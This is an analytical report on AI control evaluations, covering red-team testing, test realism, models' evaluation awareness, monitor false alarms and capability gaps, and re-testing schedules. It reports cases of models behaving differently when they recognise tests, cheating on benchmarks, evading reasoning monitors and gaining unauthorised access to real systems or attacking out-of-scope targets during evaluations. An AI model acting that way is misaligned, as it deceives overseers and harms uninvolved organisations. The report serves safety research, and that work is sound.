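Planted flaws are a good way to test many red teams because every team can attempt the same set, provided they don't discuss it. If a senior researcher needs a day to design each of ten realistic flaws, testing 20 teams takes half a day of senior time per team, and testing 40 takes a quarter of a day. Most other demands on senior time grow with the number of newcomers. Teams that find most of the planted flaws could go on to test the most important protocols, while the rest keep looking for flaws under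 supervision. But passing would only show that a team can find the kinds of flaw that senior researchers thought to plant.

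## Whether test settings resemble real use

Even a very good red team shows only how a protocol performs in the setting where the team attacked it. Inside an AI company, the model will have different tasks, more tools and much more ordinary work, and the protocol may do better or worse there. Realistic settings reduce this uncertainty, but they take a lot of labour to build, and some require information that only AI companies have.

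### The parts of realism

A test can resemble real work in some respects and not in others. The respects that matter for control are the tasks, the tools and permissions, the length of the work, the number of agents, and how rarely the model gets a chance to do serious harm.

Most test tasks are small programming problems with a clear right answer. At an AI company, somebody might ask the model to find out why a training run has slowed down, in code that hundreds of people have changed. Sabotage is easier to hide in this kind of work because nobody knows in advance what a good solution looks like.

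A model's tools and permissions determine which harms it can cause. If a model in a test can only edit the files in one folder, a perfect score doesn't measure what it could do with permission to start new jobs or read internal messages.

Monitors are harder to use on longer tasks. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. A task of ten actions then has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, which reviewers can handle. A task of 500 actions has a 99% chance, so reviewers would have to investigate almost every long task or make the monitor less sensitive. A model that works for days can also spread an attack over many small steps.

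A test with one agent can't reveal an attack that needs two. Each agent could make a change that looks harmless by itself, and a monitor that reads their records separately would find nothing wrong. As with combinations of safeguards, the number of pairs to check grows quickly.

Tests often give an AI opportunities to cause harm because researchers want to learn something from every run. Such opportunities may be very rare in real use, in which case a larger share of a monitor's alarms would be false. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical monitor that catches 90% of sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks.

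| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tasks with sabotage | 500 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 90 |
| False alarms | 5 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 99% | 0.9% |

The monitor is equally accurate in both columns, but in real use its reviewers would see about 110 false alarms for each correct one. Researchers can calculate this ratio from the two error rates without running a million tasks, but they can't calculate how carefully reviewers will read the next alarm after dismissing a hundred.

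### Why researchers use simple settings anyway

A small group can run a simple setting on its own computers and publish all the files. If another group tests a different protocol in the same setting, any large difference in scores probably comes from the protocols. Newcomers can also start work without anyone's permission, which matters a good deal when the field is growing quickly.

Test scores may predict little about real use. OpenAI has unusually direct evidence of this because it can see both test results and real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in comparable real work. The test measured whether an agent respects the warnings it meets during a long task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according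 to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Because the gap varies so much, the test can rank models in the wrong order. For example, if the model with the smallest gap scores 50% in the test and the model with the largest gap scores 40%, their success rates in real use are about 60% and 77%. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test to real cases only approximately, and they studied how models behave, not how well a protocol restrains them. But nobody outside the companies could have made even this approximate comparison.

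Outsiders have trouble copying a company's systems because the code and internal tools are secret, and the records of real work contain confidential information about customers and staff. The systems also change constantly. Control researchers would most like to have an exact description of a company's defences, but the company has a good security reason not to publish one.

UK AISI nevertheless made considerable progress toward realistic tests from outside the AI companies. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. They studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, worked and built an imitation of it. A second model played the user and supplied the results of the first model's tool calls. For comparison, they had records of real work by colleagues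 at the institute, who used Claude Code every day.

The researchers ran their colleagues' ordinary tasks through the imitation environment to separate the realism of the environment from the realism of the task. They then showed models pairs of records, one real and one imitation, and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most models did worse than guessing. When the task gave the model an opportunity for sabotage, every model tested identified the imitation more often than it had with ordinary tasks.

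A small team can therefore build a convincing environment for ordinary programming without a company's help. Making a dangerous opportunity look ordinary is harder, and Souly and colleagues think this difficulty may be unavoidable for high-stakes tasks that models don't yet do in real use. They found no confirmed sabotage, but they point out that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of escaping detection.

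### How often models recognise a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test, asking it directly whether a record comes from a test, or looking for signs of recognition in its internal workings. These methods give different numbers, and a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. This was worrying because a company could build a realistic setting before training starts and find that the finished model identifies it as a test.

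The latest figures from Anthropic are higher but measure something else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes them from the company's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each test record, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did.

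| Model | Test records scoring 6 or more |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

OpenAI's models seem to show the same trend. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from several developers whether records came from tests or real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted,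 although a model could also have answered dishonestly.

A newer model can also be better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often. In UK AISI's study, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when asked directly, the newer model was slightly better at telling the sabotage tests from real work. A company that counted only how often its models mentioned tests would have concluded that its tests were becoming more convincing.

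### What recognition does to a result

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *y* of cases when it thinks the situation is real and in a smaller share *x* when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the researchers will observe misbehaviour in

a × x + (1 − a) × y

of them. With *x* at zero, *y* at 5% and *a* at 80%, the tests show misbehaviour in 1% of cases. If the model suspects a test in only 10% of its real work, it misbehaves there in 4.5% of cases. The two values of *a* are not far-fetched. In OpenAI's comparison, the six models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, as Infobae reports.

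Researchers can't simply correct for this, because they seldom know *x* and *y*, and recognition doesn't always improve behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen found no significant change when they merely told a model that it was in a test, but the model's belief about the test's purpose did matter. Its attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when it thought the researchers were checking whether it would resist planted instructions. Telling models the right or wrong purpose also moved their scores in opposite directions, so the link is probably causal.

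One informal experiment gave a different result from OpenAI's for an Anthropic model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. It also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may not conflict with OpenAI's. peralice did the work in a couple of days, using a task that was an obvious trap, and calls it very tentative.

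Anthropic tried to measure the effect of test awareness by suppressing one of a model's internal representations of a test. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, according to a passage from the company's system card quoted on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Anthropic thought the effects on behaviour were only modest for Claude Opus 4.8. cheema mainly complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

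This uncertainty has already undermined at least one test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested. The evaluator was probably Apollo Research, since the passage on Ivanov's page also mentions Apollo's doubt that it could learn much about a model without substantial further experiments.

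Unrealistic test settings affect control evaluations less than tests of a model's intentions, because the red team makes the model attack. But a model could recognise the test and attack less well than it is able to, which would make the protocol look stronger than it is. An AI monitor could also be more suspicious in an obvious test than in daily use, where it almost never encounters sabotage.

Outside the laboratory, a model's suspicion that it is being tested may even help. If a company plants 900 false opportunities for harm among 100 real ones, and a model can't tell them apart, each one it sees has a 90% chance of being a test. That risk might deter a scheming model from attacking. The company would be safer, but it would learn less about the model from its tests.

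### Realism and containment

Realistic tests give capable models realistic tools, and in 2026 several companies found that their models had used these tools on real targets. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had reached Hugging Face's systems during a test. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

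KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at Meta and Google. Meta reported its incident on 5 August, and Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred independently, a researcher who read 3,000 records would have only a 12% chance of finding one. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either. A team that wants to use realistic tools therefore needs to monitor every run, because occasional checks would probably miss such rare cases.

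Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company paused outside evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. By the end of August, most of the paused activity had resumed with new safeguards. Such a halt, like OpenAI's restrictions on its research clusters, delays every project that needs the same kind of setting.

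Researchers can make some parts of a test realistic without weakening containment. For example, they can give a model long, difficult tasks and a hundred fellow agents inside a sealed network. Tools are the main difficulty, because ordinary software work depends on outside services, such as public collections of code. Researchers can build copies of those services, but this takes labour and the copies may give slightly wrong answers. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that such inconsistencies can reveal to a model that it is being tested, even when the test starts from a real conversation.

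Giving the model access to the real service would avoid those inconsistencies but let it affect people who never agreed to take part. UK AISI deliberately accepted this risk in one test, and Axios reports that Claude Mythos 5 then took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

Clearer instructions might help, since Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed within bounds if told exactly which systems they could touch. In a control evaluation, a list of permitted targets could reveal the test, although researchers could write the limits as ordinary workplace rules. They would also be relying on the model to obey, which a control evaluation isn't supposed to assume. Anthropic concludes more broadly that test environments need the same security as any other system that runs its models. That seems right, and the added security makes each realistic setting more expensive.

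### What sharing would require

If every group has to build its own realistic test settings, most of the extra labour in a surge will go into duplicated work. Shared settings would avoid this, but they need people to maintain them, records of real work to copy, safe places to run them, and access for outsiders to company systems, and money can pay for part of each.

| Shared resource | What money can buy within weeks or months | What needs an AI company's consent |
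|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Engineers to repair and update settings | Early access to new models |
| Records of real work | Records from other organisations, and people to anonymise them | Records from the AI company's own staff |
| Secure test sites | Hardware, isolation and round-the-clock monitoring | Running unreleased models there |
| Outside evaluators | Salaries and computing power | Access to internal systems, and permission to publish |

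Maintaining the test settings is the easiest part to solve with more money. OpenAI has found that a setting which seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so no setting stays useful for long. If a third of the 50 settings in the invented programme needed rebuilding for each new generation, and three generations appeared in a year, the work would occupy about eight engineers full-time, assuming two person-months per setting. They could start with the tool Li and colleagues have published, which lets anyone check how easily models recognise a given test.

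A funder could also get records of ordinary work fairly quickly by paying several software firms to record how their staff use AI agents. UK AISI used the records of its own staff in the same way. Code can identify its owner even without names, so somebody would have to check each record. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 records would take 2,500 hours, or about 16 months of one person's work.

A software firm's records would be better than much of what outsiders have now. Li and colleagues collected 333 records of real use, mostly from public sources, and warn that the collection probably doesn't match any company's traffic. But the firm's records wouldn't show a model helping to train its successor. Only a few AI companies have records of that work, which is among the most dangerous a misaligned model could do.

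A funder can order the hardware for a secure site at once, but testing the site carefully before a strong model runs there takes longer. Sharing a site also concentrates the risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later Anthropic review of 481 million transcripts brought the company's count to four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Meta's incident also happened in testing by that partner, Irregular. If many companies depend on one site, a fault there can stop all their tests at once. But a few good security engineers can protect one site better than they can protect twenty sites.

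The most realistic place to run tests is inside the company itself, which outsiders can enter only by agreement. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, and can talk to the staff responsible, depending on what an evaluation needs. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months.

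Under these terms, a control researcher could learn what real work at OpenAI looks like but might not be able to share it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An assessor who built an accurate copy of OpenAI's internal systems would probably have to leave the copy at OpenAI.

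A law like the one Amodei proposes could remove the need for AI companies' consent. Until such a law passes, a funder that wants realistic tests of the companies' internal work has to negotiate with them. Even after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised outside access on 12 September, the company took about nine weeks to sign the first agreements. In a three-month surge, a delay of that length would leave evaluators about a month for testing.

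## Whether results hold for stronger models

Even a month of excellent testing inside an AI company produces results about only one model, which the company may soon replace. Testers can reuse some of their work on each new model but have to repeat the rest. The more they have to repeat, the less a one-time surge in testing can achieve.

### What testers can reuse

Test software stays useful longest as models get stronger, because a program that starts a run, records what happens and calculates a score works in much the same way however capable the model is. UK AISI released Inspect, its framework for testing language models, in April 2024 and was still building on it in June 2026. In October 2025 it added ControlArena, a library that makes control experiments easier to repeat. Procedures also carry over, such as having the blue team commit to its protocol first. Trained staff keep most of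 their judgement about what makes a setting fair, though they have to learn how the new model behaves.

Test settings carry over less well. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The institute expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, so the test can't show which of the two Astra models is stronger.

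The institute can still reuse much of the network. Vishal Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access than the researchers intended. The next version will correct this and test two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. But its scores won't be comparable with the old ones unless the institute reruns the older models.

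Measured failure rates are the least reusable results. If a protocol stops every attack in 300 runs, that result applies only to attacks by the model tested. The judgement that a monitor is strong enough also depends on a comparison with that model, so it has to be made again when the model changes. Companies change their protocols too. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and wider monitoring for Astra and similar models, so an older failure rate might describe a protocol and a model that the company no longer uses.

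Results showing that a safeguard failed stay valid longer than results showing that it worked. If a weaker model got past a safeguard, a stronger one probably could too, and the company can start repairing the safeguard without testing it again. Finding flaws is also what inexperienced red teams do best, so their most useful work in a surge would be the work that stays valid longest.

### The gap between the monitor and the model

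Trusted monitoring is especially vulnerable to improvements in the models being monitored. To catch sabotage in code, the monitor has to work out what the code does and recognise that it is harmful. A stronger model can write code that the monitor can't fully analyse, and can better predict what the monitor will flag. The monitor's catch rate can therefore fall even if the monitor stays the same.

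Chess ratings give a rough idea of how fast this could happen. The rating system predicts a player's score from the difference between the two players' ratings. If the same formula applied to monitoring, the share of sabotage the monitor caught would be

catch rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where *d* is the model's rating minus the monitor's.

| Model's rating minus the monitor's | Sabotage caught |
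|---:|---:|
| −200 | 76% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |

Suppose a company measures a catch rate of 76% and then replaces its model twice, gaining 200 points each time. The same monitor would now catch 24%, even though the original test was sound. Real monitoring may follow a different curve, but if the catch rate depends on the gap between the monitor and the model, a rate measured on one model won't hold for a stronger one.

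A stronger monitor could narrow the capability gap with the model it checks, and a cheap one may be available. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Sol scores within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. On that kind of work, a company could almost close the gap by having Sol check Astra. But both models are new and come from the same developer, so a company that can't assume Astra isn't scheming would need a good reason to assume that Sol isn't. The company would have to establish trust again each time it adopted a new monitor, but the gap would widen if it kept an old one.

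A weak monitor can do better if it can read the stronger model's reasoning, which may plainly state a plan that the monitor could never have worked out from the code. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it is weak evidence about Astra's behavior in ordinary use. It is quite relevant to control, though, because a red team gives the model much the same instruction. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But the problem may be getting worse, since the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, reports that this model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

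A design change could also undermine a monitor, even if the new model were no more capable than the old one. OpenAI built Astra with looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that this alarmed several safety experts, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read their models' reasoning at all. Before using significant new algorithms in training, Anthropic now assesses how they would affect monitoring, according to Mathur's article on the company's delay. This precaution is sensible because a company that discovers the problem only after training must either do without the monitor or give up the model.

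### Two comparisons of Astra and Sol

In UK AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked to in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

A company that had planned its safeguards around Sol's rate would have expected its reviewers to see 63 cases in 1,000 such runs with Astra, but they would have seen 292. GPT-5.5 never did it, so a team that had tested only that model would have had no reason to plan for any cases.

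OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol gave the opposite result. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, its checks flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. Both results could be correct, since UK AISI studied cyberattacks with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, while OpenAI studied ordinary programming. UK AISI also considers it a major limitation that the model may have recognised the simulation. Because the results disagree, researchers can't estimate each new generation's failure rate by multiplying the old rate by a standard factor. For these two models, that factor would be well above one in UK AISI's study and about a half in OpenAI's.

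Both comparisons cover only how often a model misbehaves. To estimate its total risk, a company also needs to know how often a control protocol fails to stop that misbehavior, and each new model can change both rates.

### How long a result lasts

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, 60 days after Claude Opus 5. Suppose the company starts using each model on its release date and can't rely on the results from the previous one. If a new evaluation takes 30 days, the company has valid results for half the time before the next model arrives. If it takes 10 days, the results cover five-sixths of that time. For an evaluation that takes *t* days and models that arrive *T* days apart, the share of time covered is

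1 − t/T,

or zero if the evaluation takes longer than the interval.

| Time to finish the evaluation | New model every 30 days | New model every 60 days | New model every 120 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 days | 67% | 83% | 92% |
| 30 days | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 60 days | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Most companies release models more often than the dates for one product line suggest. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days after Opus 5.5. But two successive models may be similar enough for some old results to remain useful. Testers who get a model before its release can also finish sooner, but if the company is still training it, they would have to check that the final version behaves the same way.

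Even with these qualifications, most of the labour in control evaluations is probably recurrent. In the invented programme of 50 test settings, building the settings took 100 person-months. If each setting also needs a red-team campaign of 20 person-days for every new model, testing one model takes 1,000 person-days. Six models a year would require 6,000 person-days, or about 300 person-months, so re-testing would take three times as much labour in the first year as building the settings did. A company would need about 25 permanent staff to do it. A temporary surge of staff could build the settings, but if everyone then returned to their old jobs, the test results would soon be out of date.

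A team of about 48 could finish the 1,000 person-days of work in 30 calendar days, or roughly 21 working days. To finish in 10 calendar days, the company would need about 143 people, who would then have nothing to re-test for the following 50 days. It could borrow engineers for each round, as Anthropic did for its security work, but only if they were skilled enough at red-teaming. It would be cheaper to start with the ten settings where a failure would be most dangerous. About 29 people could test those in the first 10 days and then continue with the others.

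Computing power can greatly speed up the repetition of old attacks with a new model, which a program can do within hours. If the results for the old model are on file, 430 new runs at $5 each are usually enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, provided they come from enough different settings. This is a good first check because a large increase is reason for the company to restrict the model at once. A good score is less informative, since people found the old attacks with a weaker model and the new model may be capable of others.

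### Waiting periods

A company can also gain testing time by delaying its use of a new model. Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require are meant mainly to slow AI systems' work on improving their successors, but they also give testers time before a new model starts on capabilities research.

With a 14-day wait, a team that needs 10 days to re-test finishes before the model starts on this research, while a team that needs 30 days finishes 16 days too late. A 60-day wait would be long enough for both. For each day a company cuts from its testing, it can therefore shorten the wait by a day without losing any safety, which is a good commercial reason to pay for faster re-testing.

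If companies kept producing models at the present rate of one every 60 days, a longer wait of 90 days would mean that the newest model that could do capabilities research was always between 90 and 150 days old. Testers would have had at least three months with it, and the company would have trained one or two newer models in the meantime.

Mathur reports that the waiting period doesn't apply to security, alignment and safety work, which a new model can start as soon as Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. This exemption is understandable, because a delay would slow safety research while rivals carried on. But subtle sabotage could also mislead a company for longest in safety research. A control team would want more time to test a model in that role, and the waiting period doesn't provide any. Tech Trenches makes a related complaint, that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities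 research and what counts as safety research.

A company that waits alone also loses ground to its competitors. Amodei considers Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A 90-day wait could use up most of such a lead, which is partly why he wants a law that would bind everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports him as saying that Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait over time.

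The company has other ways to slow its schedule. It has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can keep up, Scripps News reports, and it has held one frontier model back from full internal use. Test results for a model stay relevant while a company keeps using it.

### Whether the useful range will last long enough

Control is meant only for a limited range of ability, roughly that of the first models that can greatly speed up safety research. Wentworth's worries are mostly about later systems beyond that range. A more practical worry is that models could pass through the range before control research is mature enough to use.

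*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (UK AISI, 2026) examines how long today's oversight methods might last, drawing partly on interviews with 25 experts from companies, government, non-profits and universities. It concludes that existing methods largely work on current models but depend on features that future models may lack, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to game tests. It identifies more than 20 ways oversight could get worse and concludes that newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions and using control protocols would be enough to prevent harm.

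The institute's mistake about Zero Energy suggests that the range could end sooner than specialists expect. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at Astra's launch that it becomes harder to understand exactly what models can do as they grow more capable. If people can't tell what a model can do, they may not notice when it passes the point where control stops working.

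Supporters can reply that control would be valuable even if it worked only for a short time, because it would protect safety research that people later rely on. Improved trusted monitors would also extend control to stronger models, and developers could help by choosing designs that keep models' reasoning readable. UK AISI recommends that developers take such steps while current methods still work.

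The value of a surge depends heavily on how long the range lasts. Suppose control research needs 12 months to produce protocols that companies can use, and a surge would cut this to eight. If the range lasts 18 months, companies get ten months of use instead of six. If it lasts nine months, they get one month instead of none, and a funder might then wish they had spent the money on slowing development. If it lasts five years, the four months saved matter much less. A surge is therefore most valuable when the range is short but not too short, and nobody knows whether it is. Research can also help before it is finished, so the real differences would be less sharp.

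### What repeated tests would show

Researchers could already learn a good deal about whether results hold for stronger models by using an old model to monitor a much more capable new one. Five successive generations give ten pairs in which the monitor is older than the model it reviews. Running each pair 20 times in each of 50 settings would take 10,000 runs and cost $50,000 at $5 a run. Most of the labour would go into developing good attacks with each of the four newer models.

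The researchers could then use the six pairs among the first four generations to estimate how the catch rate falls as the gap grows, and predict the results for the four pairs that include the fifth. If the predictions were accurate, a company could apply an old result to a new model with a suitable margin for error, and evaluations would stay useful for longer. If the catch rate fell suddenly at some point, the company would have to re-test every model before relying on its monitor. With only five generations, one success would be encouraging but far from conclusive.

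Tests repeated on successive models give little idea which is more likely. In one set of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, the technology site The Decoder reports, three successive OpenAI models broke the rules in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs. The first figure comes from 475 runs, and if the others come from about as many, chance alone could explain the differences. Safeguards against human misuse have improved, with the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way past them rising about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But that trend reflects how hard companies worked on the safeguards as well as the models themselves, and a control protocol that nobody improved might have become weaker over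 the same period.

Such comparisons are fair only if researchers keep the test conditions the same. UK AISI has found that letting AI agents use more computing power in a test changes both how capable they appear and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. A red team that gets better with practice could also make a protocol appear to weaken, and growing evaluation awareness could make it appear to strengthen. Researchers can partly correct for this by retesting an old model alongside each new one, because a change in the old model's score shows that the test has changed. Companies would need to keep their old models available for this, including to outside researchers.

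Repeated tests also cover only known failures. UK AISI thinks that researchers could greatly expand its method of building tests from earlier incidents, but it describes spotting failures that no previous model has shown as an urgent and open problem. Some staff time on each new model therefore has to go to red teams working without a script, who will often find nothing and can't easily show that their time was well spent.
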